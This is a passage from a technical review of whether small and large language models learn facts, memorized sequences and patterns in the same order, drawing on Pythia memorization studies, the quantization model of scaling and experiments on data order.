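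A model can therefore learn more facts from a smaller collection. Gu and colleagues trained a 410M model on random subsets of the 1.28 million biographies, which made each remaining biography appear more often. Keeping 25%, 50% and 56% of them gave accuracies of 24%, 37% and 40%. Keeping 62.5% lowered each biography's frequency below the threshold, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

#### Late, missing and nested

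Merullo and colleagues give their thresholds as total counts, which a small model will eventually reach if it keeps training on similar text. Gu and colleagues give theirs as rates, and a fact that is too rare stays unlearned. The two studies measure different things, so they could both be right. Training a small OLMo model until a rare relation has appeared well over 4,000 times would help to decide between them. If the threshold is a rate, the linear representation might still not form.

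If frequency alone determines what a model learns, either kind of threshold supports Claim B, because facts above a small model's threshold are also above a large model's lower one. Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest that models of either size would learn the more frequent facts first among those above both thresholds, which supports Claim A. The small model's training history would be of little use for predicting how the large model learns the other facts. Gu and colleagues warn that tests on small models may give almost no indication of how well a larger model will learn a specialized body of facts.

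Gu and colleagues expect different kinds of real-world knowledge to have different threshold frequencies, so the jumps may be less visible on a varied source such as Wikipedia. They tested already trained models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. For each model, they found the lowest number of page views above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as a power of model size, at a different rate in each family.

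The pattern fits Claim B, but average accuracy can't show which questions each model gets right. If a small model gets 60% of a group of questions right and a large one gets 80%, up to 20% of the questions could be ones that only the small model gets right.

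## Memorized sequences: how far small models predict large ones

Researchers have compared which passages models of different sizes reproduce word for word, instead of relying on average accuracy. EleutherAI has published lists of the training passages that each Pythia model can reproduce, so anyone can check whether a larger model can reproduce every passage that a smaller one can.

### Extractable sequences

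To test a passage, researchers give the model its opening and let it continue, choosing the most probable token at each step. In most studies of Pythia, the opening (the prompt) is 32 tokens long, and the passage counts as extractable if the model's next 32 tokens all match the original. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, also used a partial memorization score:

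score = number of matching positions / 32

A continuation with 24 matching tokens scores 0.75, and an extractable passage scores 1. Because the score compares tokens position by position, a model that inserts one extra word near the start can score close to 0 even if the rest of its text is right.

Exact match is a strict test. A model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, would get all 32 right only 19% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would do so 72% of the time. Small differences between models on individual tokens can therefore become large differences in what they reproduce. Real tokens aren't independent, however. The 12B model's scores have a sharp spike at 1, which Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues take as a sign that the typical memorized passage continues well beyond 32 tokens.

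When a model memorizes a passage depends partly on when the passage appears in training. Suppose passages a, b and c appear once each, at steps 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. Two Pythia sizes that memorized each passage immediately would learn them in the same order because both see the data in the same order. For a passage that appears hundreds of times, the learning time depends more on how many copies a model needs to see. Memorized passages are therefore weak evidence about Claim A (the same order) but good evidence about Claim B (nested sets).

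### Predicting what the 12B model memorizes

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues treated each smaller model's list of memorized sequences as a prediction of the 12B model's list. They measured two things:

- Precision is the share of the smaller model's list that is also on the larger model's list.
- Recall is the share of the larger model's list that is also on the smaller model's list.

Suppose a small model memorizes 1,000 sequences, a large one memorizes 5,000, and 900 are on both lists. If the small model's list is used to predict the large one's, precision is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and recall is 900/5,000, or 0.18. The sets are nearly nested, but the small model's list misses 82% of the sequences the large model memorized. Recall is low almost entirely because the small model's list is shorter. Even if all 1,000 of its sequences were on the large model's list, recall would be only 1,000/5,000,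 or 0.20.

The researchers tested the first 64 tokens of each of Pythia's 146 million training sequences, each about 2,000 tokens long. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, which gives the length of each model's list relative to the 12B model's. This ratio is also the highest recall each model could have achieved.

| Fully trained model | Precision | Recall | Length of list relative to 12B |
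|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.55 |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.60 |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.90 |

Two checks gave similar results. Requiring 64 matching tokens instead of 32 barely changed precision but lowered recall to between 0.14 and 0.78. In the Pythia models trained on data without near-duplicates, precision ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 and recall from 0.22 to 0.81.

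Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues concluded that small models are poor predictors of which sequences large models memorize. Recall matters most for the use they had in mind, where a developer wants to be sure that a large model won't memorize certain private passages. The 12B model might still reproduce a passage that the 70M model can't, since the 70M model failed to memorize 80% of the sequences that the 12B model memorized.

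Precision matters most for Claim B, and it is high at every size. If the lists were unrelated, precision would be about 0.016, because the 12B model memorized 1.62% of all sequences.

Claim B still fails for a minority of sequences. The 12B model's list has about 2.4 million sequences, and the 6.9B model's list has about 10% fewer. About 250,000 of the sequences on the 6.9B model's list (11.6%) are not on the 12B model's list.

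Some of these 250,000 sequences may be borderline cases. Of the sequences that the 12B model could reproduce 86% of the way through training, 5.7% were no longer extractable at the end. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 sequences from each of several models' lists and found that 10% to 20% weren't extractable when they repeated the test. They suspect small numerical differences in hardware and software. Their samples excluded code and repetitive text, so the rate may not apply to the full lists. It is hard to say how many of the 250,000 sequences are real exceptions without knowing how often a repeated test gives the same result, or how much two models of the same size differ when trained with different seeds.

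### A smaller model or an earlier checkpoint

An early checkpoint of the 12B model is another possible predictor. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so fully training a 2.8B model takes about 23% as much compute as fully training the 12B model. The table compares predictors that take similar amounts of compute to train.

| Predictor | Cost relative to the full 12B run | Recall |
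|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 0.554 |
| 12B, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 0.658 |
| 12B, after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.575 |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.795 |
| 12B, after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.711 |

At each level of compute, the smaller model has higher recall than the checkpoint. The comparison is approximate because the researchers tested checkpoints only on the first 23 million sequences, which the earliest checkpoint had already trained on. An earlier draft of their paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

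They also compared partly trained models of every size. Below about 1% of the compute used to train the 12B model, larger models predicted its memorization better than smaller ones. Between about 1% and 10%, size made no difference, and from about 10%, the smallest model trained with that much compute predicted best. They recommend training such a model with the sensitive passages placed early in its data, so that the test covers them.

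The checkpoint results also show that memorization continues long after a model first trains on a passage. The earliest 12B checkpoint could reproduce only half of the sequences that the finished model could, although it had trained on all of them at least once.

Memorization may be detectable from loss before a model can reproduce a passage exactly. In the 1B model, Eichin and colleagues found that by step 256, the average loss on frequently repeated passages the model would later memorize had diverged from the loss on comparison passages. For rare passages, this happened by step 1,000. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the loss was 84% accurate at identifying which passages the finished model would memorize. Adding measures of how training updates affected each passage raised accuracy to 91%. In the 6.9B model, the figures were 77% and 88%.

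These accuracies come from 128 passages per model, half of them memorized, whereas fewer than 2% of passages in the full training data are memorized. If a classifier with 91% accuracy made errors equally often on memorized and unmemorized passages, only about one in seven of the passages it flagged in the full data would be memorized. It could still help rank passages by risk, but the results don't overturn the earlier finding that checkpoints are unreliable predictors.

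### Repeated text and rare text

The high precision between sizes could mostly reflect repetition in the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, the passages memorized by every size were mostly unusual text such as code, or heavily repeated text such as software licenses. If a model memorizes any text, it is likely to memorize a license that appears thousands of times.

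Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the sequences memorized by Pythia models into three kinds:

- Recited sequences have at least six duplicates in the training data.
- Reconstructed sequences follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a series of increasing numbers, so a model can complete them without having memorized them.
- Recollected sequences are the rest, which are rare and follow no such pattern.

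Recited sequences made up the majority of memorized sequences at every model size. The number of each kind increased with size, but recollected sequences increased fastest, from 4.5% of the total in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model. Based on the precision and recall figures for the same models, the 12B model memorized about 4.4 times as many sequences as the 70M model overall, but roughly 11 times as many recollected ones.

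The 12B model's memorized sequences changed in a similar way during training. The share of recited sequences fell and the share of recollected ones rose, until reconstructed sequences suddenly increased about 86% of the way through. Larger models and longer training therefore both add rarer passages. But these are shares of a total, so they don't show that the passages a 12B model adds late in training are the ones that smaller models never memorize.

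Repetition in the training data still affects memorization in newer models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 would reproduce the next 50 tokens of passages from its training data. The model did so in 0.2% of attempts for passages that occurred once, 0.9% for those that occurred two to nine times, and 2.8% for those that occurred at least ten times. The 0.2% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 86 passages.

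Extractability can also overstate how much a model has memorized. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B could reproduce, removed every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model. More than 60% of the sequences were still extractable. The retrained model may have learned them from near-copies or predicted them from general patterns. This test used 25-token prompts and continuations, which are easier to complete than the 32-token ones used for Pythia.

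If this is also common in Pythia, some of the overlap between sizes reflects a shared ability to predict formulaic text. The effect may also grow with model size. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a metric to separate memorized sequences from those that a model could predict anyway. Larger models had more of both, but the memorized share of extractable sequences generally fell.

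A smaller model's partial matches may help identify what a larger model will memorize. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on passages from books. Larger models could exactly reproduce some passages that smaller models could reproduce with a few changes. They also gave higher probabilities to passages that smaller models had memorized. This fits Claim B in a different model family, although the evidence comes from charts of particular books, not a count of exceptions.

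### Whether position in training matters

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues expected the 12B model to memorize more of the text it trained on last, since it would have had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. To test this, they counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512. These counts would follow a Poisson distribution if every sequence had the same small chance of being memorized, regardless of its position in the training order. The counts fit that distribution closely, so the researchers concluded that position had little effect and that moving a passage to the beginning or end of training wouldn't prevent memorization.

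This test could easily miss a modest trend. At a rate of 1.62%, a batch contains about eight memorized sequences. If the rate rose steadily by 10% over training, the variance of the counts would exceed the Poisson variance by less than 1%. Most memorized sequences also have copies elsewhere in the data, so the position of any single copy may matter little.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a clear effect with a different method. They defined memorization as the difference between a model's log-probability for a sequence and what it would have been without training on that sequence. The second quantity is unobservable, so they estimated it from held-out text:

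memorization = (change on the trained sequences) − (change on held-out sequences)

Both changes are measured from the checkpoint just before the model trained on the sequences. For example, if the average log-probability rises by 100 on the trained sequences and by 60 on held-out ones, the estimated memorization is 40. The method assumes that the trained sequences would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them. It estimates average memorization for a group of sequences, not for individual ones.

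Lesci and colleagues applied the method to 14,300 training sequences in the eight original sizes of Pythia. They used the models trained on data without near-duplicates and stopped before the data repeated. Training on a sequence had a larger immediate effect on memorization early in training, when the learning rate was high. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten much of the early text and remembered the most recent sequences best. The researchers suggest that large early updates overwrite what came before, while smaller later updates leave more of it intact.

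Larger models kept more of the effect, and the 70M model kept none of it beyond the checkpoint where it first appeared. The 70M model can still reproduce hundreds of thousands of sequences. The effect was averaged over mostly rare text, so it is a poor guide to how models learn passages with many copies.

The pattern over training time was similar enough between sizes that the 410M model's results predicted the 12B model's. The 70M and 160M models' results predicted them less reliably, possibly because those models' training was unstable. These averages suggest that position and learning rate have similar effects at different sizes. They don't show that the models memorize the same passages, so they don't conflict with the low recall that Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues found.

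A later experiment controlled when passages appeared. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text, into which they had inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random how many times each item appeared, from 0 to 256. In separate runs of the 1B model, they placed all the insertions in one part of training:

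- When the insertions were only in the first quarter, the finished model hadn't memorized them.
- When they were only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout.

Position therefore matters when all copies of a passage are close together, contrary to the practical conclusion of the Pythia paper. The Poisson result may still be accurate for ordinary training data, where copies are usually scattered. The Hubble runs that varied position used only one model size, so they don't show whether larger models would also forget the early passages.

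Wei and colleagues also found that the 8B model memorized less when the same insertions were spread over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The number of copies was identical, so memorization depended on their frequency relative to other text, as it did in the experiments with artificial biographies.

### Speed and forgetting

A larger model might memorize more because it needs fewer exposures, because it forgets less, or both. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) studied both possibilities in models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It counted a training token as memorized if the token was the model's top prediction given the correct preceding text, which is a looser definition than extractability.

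On 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorize 90% of it, even when the learning rate was the same for every size. Larger models also generally memorized more of the data before overfitting began (the point where loss on held-out text starts to rise). On a 39-billion-token collection, larger models needed fewer updates to reach a given accuracy. Smaller models were faster at first only when they filled in hidden words in the Wikipedia text instead of predicting the next word, and larger models overtook them at around 60% to 70% accuracy.

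To measure forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained models once on a set of new text, then resumed training on the usual data. Accuracy on the new text fell quickly at first, then leveled off. It leveled off at a higher point in larger models, which the researchers interpreted as less forgetting.

Both findings partly reflect larger models' better prediction of text in general. A larger model predicts more tokens correctly even in unseen text, so its accuracy on training text will rise faster and fall to a higher level even if it memorizes nothing. Lesci and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting the change on held-out text and still found that memorization lasted longer in larger models. In Hubble, the 8B model memorized text after fewer copies than the 1B model did, and the test included items that neither model had trained on. These controlled results support both original conclusions.

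*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) separated the effects of model size and earlier training by inserting new sequences at three stages of training in the 160M and 2.8B Pythia models. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of these sequences. The 2.8B model also memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40. A large model's advantage may therefore come partly from predicting ordinary text better, since a passage that is already fairly predictable leaves less to memorize.

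Eichin and colleagues agree that larger models forget less, but say their results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster. They sampled from each model's own list of memorized sequences, so they didn't compare sizes on the same passages. A larger model's list includes more rare passages, which could hide faster memorization.

To explain forgetting, they simulated training updates at saved checkpoints of Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters and measured how each update would change the loss on a memorized passage. Updates from other text tended to increase the loss on frequently repeated passages, so the model needed more copies to keep them memorized. The same updates had little effect on rare memorized passages, which may be why a few exposures were enough to memorize them. Interference with repeated passages was weaker in larger models. The simulations left out part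 of the optimizer's calculation because the Pythia models don't come with the optimizer data it requires.

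## Why models of different sizes might share an order

Models of different sizes could share a learning order because their training text has the same statistics, because they train on the same passages in the same sequence, or because the training method favors some patterns over others. More than one of these explanations could be true. Reshuffling the training data should change an order that comes from the sequence of passages, but not one that comes from the statistics of the text.

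### Learning in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory in which the text determines the order. They suppose that what a language model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might continue a numbered list. The theory makes three assumptions:

- A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has.
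- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
- The share of tokens that each quantum helps to predict follows a power law, so a few quanta are useful constantly and most are useful rarely.

The kth most used quantum helps to predict a share of tokens

p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

where a larger α means that use falls off faster. If α is 0.5, the 100th quantum is useful 1,000 times less often than the first.

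Now suppose that each quantum takes up C parameters. A model with N parameters has room for about

n ≈ N / C

quanta, so ten times the parameters gives ten times the quanta. For data, suppose that a model learns a quantum once the training text contains τ examples of its use. A text of D tokens contains about D · p(k) examples for the kth quantum, so the last one that a model can learn is the one for which D · p(n) = τ. Substituting the power law gives

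n ∝ (D / τ)^(1 / (α + 1))

When α is 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, so ten times the data gives 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as many quanta. Extra data helps less than extra parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last, and collecting enough examples of it takes more text. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as n^(−α), so ten times the parameters cuts it to 32% of its previous value, and ten times the data cuts it to 46%.

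The lower of the two limits determines how many quanta a model has. In the invented example below, α is 0.5, C is 1,000 parameters and τ is 100 examples. The small model has 100,000 parameters, enough for 100 quanta, and the large one has 1 million, enough for 1,000.

| Training tokens | Quanta with enough examples | Small model has | Large model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 300,000 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
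| 3 million | 510 | 100 | 510 |
| 30 million | 2,360 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under this theory, models of every size learn the quanta in the same order (Claim A), a larger model learns all the quanta that a smaller one does (Claim B), and size determines only where learning stops. Claim C also follows, even for single tokens, because two models with the same loss must have learned the same quanta.

Claim B depends on every quantum needing the same capacity. Suppose quantum X needs 5 units of capacity and lowers the loss by 10, while Y and Z each need 3 units and lower the loss by 6. A model with 5 units does best by learning X, but a model with 6 units does best by learning Y and Z, so the larger model lacks X even though the smaller one has it.

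### Why larger models would go further but not sooner

In the table, the large model learns no faster than the small one until the small one reaches its capacity. The data threshold τ is the same for both, so each quantum becomes learnable at the same point in training. Michaud and colleagues also consider a single pass through the data, assuming that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p(k). This gives the same exponent, and again the learning time doesn't depend on model size. They acknowledge that in practice larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data.

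The theory therefore needs a further assumption to account for earlier learning by larger models, such as a threshold that falls with size. For linear representations, Merullo and colleagues found counts of about 4,000 for OLMo 1B and 1,000 for OLMo 7B. If τ were also four times lower in the larger model and α were 0.5, the larger model would learn about 2.5 times as many quanta from the same text, provided that neither model had reached its capacity.

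This would leave the order unchanged only if τ fell by the same factor for every quantum. Suppose the training data contains one example of a certain fact per 1,000 tokens and one example of a certain grammatical rule per 2,000. A small model that needs 100 examples of each learns the fact after 100,000 tokens and the rule after 200,000. If a large model needs 80 examples of the fact but only 30 of the rule, it learns the rule after 60,000 tokens and the fact after 80,000. Larger models could therefore learn everything sooner but in a different order.

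### Tests on an artificial task and on Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on small networks and an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 bits and a marker for one subtask. Each subtask used a different set of three bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4.

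The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly. A network did not learn a given subtask if its size or the amount of data was below a certain threshold.

The fit was imperfect in ways that matter for comparing sizes. A subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, which affects the timing but not the order. Results also varied more across network sizes than across amounts of data. Michaud and colleagues suspect that size affects optimization as well as capacity, and they suggest that a network's initial weights may influence which subtasks it learns. If initial weights do have this effect, two small networks could end up learning somewhat different subtasks, even in a problem built to suit the theory.

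In Pythia language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, average loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set fell as a power of size, with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models. The largest model broke the trend and was left out of the fit. It may have broken the trend because of its incorrect initial settings, which Izzo pointed out.

Under the theory, an exponent of 0.083 for parameters implies one of about 0.077 for training steps. The measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06, so loss fell more slowly during training than predicted. In the artificial problem, loss fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The theory therefore predicts the order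 of learning better than its timing.

The losses on individual tokens are harder to reconcile with the quantization model. If each token depended on a single quantum, its loss would drop once as model size increased. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens like this, but most improved at several sizes. They call the latter polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

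Polygenic tokens don't by themselves rule out a shared order. If a token benefits from the 5th, 40th and 90th quanta, its loss depends only on how many quanta the model has learned. The loss would cross a fixed threshold at the same place in the sequence for every model that got that far. A bigger difficulty is that there may be no discrete quanta. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and that treating learning as gradual might be simpler than supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta.

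"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looks for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. It takes 10,000 tokens that the model predicted almost perfectly and groups those whose losses would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, against an expected 1.08. The difference is within the estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, but the method is imprecise, and on the artificial problem it gave about 1.1 when the true exponent was 1.4.

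The theory is therefore compatible with Pythia's losses, but Michaud and colleagues searched for groups in only one Pythia model, so these results don't show that different sizes have the same quanta.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

Like frequency, simplicity could set a learning order. Gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, often finds simple solutions before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. The clearest case is a two-layer network with no nonlinear operations between the layers, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

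Suppose that a pattern has strength s in the data and that the network has so far learned it to strength u. Under standard simplifications, including small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs,

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

with time measured in units that absorb the learning rate. Progress is slow while u is close to zero, then accelerates, and stops when u reaches s. The time to get halfway is about

t ≈ ln(s / u₀) / (2s)

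where u₀ is the starting strength. If u₀ is 0.001, a pattern with s = 4 takes 1.04 units of time and one with s = 1 takes 3.45. The network learns the strong pattern while it has barely started on the weak one.

Between these rises, the loss is nearly level and the network's weights are close to a saddle point, where the loss is flat but some changes to the weights would still lower it. Researchers therefore call this process saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

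Size limits how many patterns a network can learn. A linear network with ten hidden units can hold at most ten independent patterns, and its best solution keeps the ten strongest. A network with 100 hidden units learns those ten first and then continues. As in the quantization model, the two networks should learn in the same order, with the smaller one stopping earlier and learning a subset of what the larger one learns. Size could also affect speed by changing the starting strength or the learning rate. If a larger network started with u₀ at 0.01, it would learn the two patterns at about 0.75 and 2.30, both sooner but still in the same order. Unlike the simple data threshold, this account allows larger models to learn earlier without changing the order.

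Language models are not linear, so the equation is only a guide. The progression from unigrams to longer n-grams fits the general idea, and Belrose and colleagues found its first two steps at every Pythia size they tested. In the equation, weak patterns rise more slowly as well as later, so the main rise takes four times as long for a pattern with s = 1 as for one with s = 4. But when Wang and colleagues sorted tokens from their 1.5B model into 40 groups by learning time, the drops in loss had very similar shapes in all of them. The difference may come from their optimizer, Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates and can speed up learning from weak signals.

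Another explanation is that some patterns take more text to detect than others. With P examples, chance produces correlations of about 1/√P, so a real correlation of 0.1 stands out after roughly 100 examples, while one of 0.01 takes about 10,000. Correlations are usually stronger between nearby words than distant ones, so a model should learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. The amount of text required is a property of the language, so it is the same for models of every size. A small model may lack the capacity to use a pattern that it has enough text to detect, but a large model wouldn't detect the pattern with less text.

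Artificial languages are useful for studying learning order because researchers know exactly which patterns they contain. Wang and colleagues cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues on learning curves for text generated from a hierarchical grammar. They also point out that much of the research in this area is small-scale and has had limited testing on real text.

### Randomizing the evidence for a fact

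In natural text, frequent patterns also tend to be simple and short-range, so observing when models learn them can't separate the effects of these properties. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi separated them by assigning evidence to facts at random.

Each fact in his artificial language had a right answer and an alternative. He varied the depth of the evidence, meaning the complexity of the statistic a model needed to tell the two apart. At a given depth, no simpler statistic favored either answer. Parity is an extreme example of deep evidence. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of four cues are present, knowing about any three of them gives no information about the answer.

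The first experiment had 225 facts and five depths, with each fact otherwise identical across depths. Picozzi ran it with 12 seeds. Within each seed, the runs he compared started from the same weights and received their batches in the same order. Among facts learned fairly early, between the 10th and 20th percentiles of learning time, learning took about 4.3 times as long with the deepest evidence as with the shallowest. Depth delayed a lasting preference for the right answer, but it didn't delay the first movement of the model's preferences in either direction.

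The second experiment tested whether this depended on the model's design or on how he built the evidence. He trained small models in the style of GPT-2, GPT-NeoX and Llama on two artificial languages, one based on copying from a distant position and the other on the parity of four cues. Facts came in 384 matched blocks, and each fact had shallow evidence in one run and deep evidence in another, with the same number of exposures. Over 96 runs, learning from deep evidence took 1.75 to 2.86 times as long across the six combinations of design and language. The confidence intervals for all six delays excluded zero, while all 12 intervals from control comparisons included it.

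These experiments are the strongest evidence here that the statistics of the text cause part of the learning order, because nothing else differed systematically between the facts. They also show that frequency isn't enough to predict the order, since one item can take several times longer to learn than another that appears just as often if its evidence is deeper. The basic quantization model orders quanta only by frequency of use, although Michaud and colleagues suggest that some quanta may depend on others.

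The second experiment doesn't test the effect of model size, because all three designs had four layers and the same width. Deeper evidence could delay learning at every size, but by a different factor in each. Suppose that fact a is twice as rare as fact b but has shallower evidence. If depth of evidence delays b by a factor of 3 in a small model, the small model learns a first. If it delays b by a factor of only 1.5 in a large model, the large model learns b first. Running the same experiment with several widths and numbers of layers would show whether this happens.

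### When a shared data order matters

Pythia models of different sizes see their training data in the same order. How much this adds to their agreement should depend on how many examples a model needs to learn something. In an earlier theory by Hutter, which Michaud and colleagues discuss, one occurrence is enough to learn a feature. Suppose item x is twice as common as item y and both occur at random. Then y will appear first in one shuffle out of three. Under this theory, two models trained on different shuffles would often learn x and y in different orders, while two models that share a shuffle would learn them in the same order.

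If learning takes 100 occurrences, chance differences in data order average out, and the rarer item would reach 100 first in fewer than one shuffle in 100,000. A shared data order should therefore have little effect on common grammatical patterns and a much larger effect on rare facts and on passages that a model memorizes after a few exposures. It could also affect common items if their occurrences are bunched together.

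Comparisons between runs with different data orders show that much of the learning order doesn't depend on a shared shuffle. Michaelov and colleagues found nearly identical n-gram curves in PolyPythias runs with different seeds, and the ages of acquisition in Chang and colleagues' five shuffled runs had a correlation of 0.84. Wang and colleagues also show examples of tokens whose loss dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds. All of these comparisons are between models of the same size.

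Random shuffles still give a model roughly the same mix of text throughout training. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, made a much larger change. They trained Pythia models from 14M to 1B on 300 billion tokens, using the same 2,048-token sequences in every run. One version was in random order, and the others sorted the sequences from low to high by one of three scores:

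- the average age at which people learn the words in the sequence
- the average frequency of its words, so that sequences with rarer words came first
- the variety of its verbs, calculated as the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs

The 1B model had only the random and verb-variety versions.

Elgaar and Amiri looked for stages using the method that van der Wal and colleagues had applied to different seeds, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states based on statistics of its weights. They fitted one set of states to the 14M runs in all four data orders. The models went through the states in the same sequence under every data order, but the time they spent in each state varied. Sorting by word frequency kept them longer in the second state, and sorting by age or verb variety kept them longer in the third.

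This is weaker evidence about learning order than it may seem, because the states describe weights, not predictions, and the joint analysis covers only the 14M size. For example, if the average size of the weights mostly rises during training, any run will pass through low, middle and high states in that order, whatever the model learns.

Data order had larger effects on the models' test results. Elgaar and Amiri used BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On questions about phrases such as "at most", models trained in order of word frequency scored about 14 percentage points lower on average than those trained in random order. At 70M parameters, the frequency-sorted model scored 44% and the random-order model 76%, but at 410M the frequency-sorted model was slightly ahead, with 89% against 86%. Some of these differences could be due to chance,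 because only the 14M and 31M models were trained with more than one random seed.

Data order also affected late training more in small models. With randomly ordered data, the loss of small models eventually began to rise, and a measure of saturation in the output layer rose sharply for models up to 160M parameters. Sorted data kept that measure lower, but the difference between random and sorted data had mostly disappeared at 410M. Late training is therefore a poor stage for comparing the learning orders of very small and larger models, because the small ones may have a problem that the larger ones don't.

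Sorting also changed which kinds of text came first. Frequency order, for instance, put much of the computer code early and much of the web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from that of subject matter, so they suggest sorting within each source.

### How the three explanations compare

Corpus statistics are the best-supported explanation for the broad order. Changing only the evidence for a fact changes when a model learns it, and the n-gram stages appear in the same sequence under different shuffles. Another of Picozzi's experiments also supports this explanation, although it tested what models learn rather than when. He trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of artificial languages. Switching to the other language in a pair changed the relationships among a model's predictions almost exactly as the languages'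 known probabilities implied. Switching the architecture, with language and capacity held fixed, changed those relationships very little.

A shared data order could inflate the agreement between Pythia sizes on individual tokens, although it can't explain agreement between runs that used different orders. If learning times had a correlation of 0.75 between the original 70M and 410M runs, and an average of 0.70 between PolyPythias runs of those sizes with different seeds, the shared order would add little to the agreement. If the second correlation were 0.4, the shared order would account for much of the apparent consistency. The comparison would need separate results for rare tokens, where the effect should be largest.

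The training method is the hardest explanation to isolate. The n-gram stages appeared across different architectures in the Parc models, and Belrose and colleagues found that a longer warmup made no consistent difference. But these studies all trained networks by gradient descent to predict the next token, and simplicity bias is partly a property of gradient descent. The training method may make models learn strong patterns first, with the text determining which patterns are strong.

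Optimizers could also change how learning is spread over time. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative to the quantization model, called the Domino model, in which learning times depend on the optimizer. With an adaptive optimizer such as SignGD, which uses only the direction of each parameter's gradient, the time to learn the nth skill is proportional to n. The 100th skill then takes 100 times as long as the first, compared with 1,000 times in the quantization model with α at 0.5. The order is the same in both, but the learning times are much closer together in the Domino model. Small differences between language models are more likely to reverse the order of skills with close learning times, so a change of optimizer could reduce the measured agreement even if it didn't favor different skills.

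## Whether larger models only reach the same stages sooner

Models that share a learning order would differ most simply in speed. A larger model would go through the same stages as a smaller one, only earlier, and Claim C (coinciding trajectories) would hold once the horizontal axis was adjusted for the difference in speed. But "earlier" can refer to training steps, training tokens or computation, and a larger model can be earlier by one of these measures and later by another.

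### One stage on four axes

Suppose a 410M model reaches some stage after 20 billion training tokens and a 12B model reaches it after 10 billion, both with batches of 2 million tokens. In the table, compute is the estimated number of arithmetic operations, 6 × parameters × tokens, and the validation losses are invented.

| Measure of progress | 410M model | 12B model | Which is sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
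| Steps | 10,000 | 5,000 | 12B |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 10 billion | 12B |
| Compute | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 410M |
| Validation loss | 2.8 | 2.8 | Neither |

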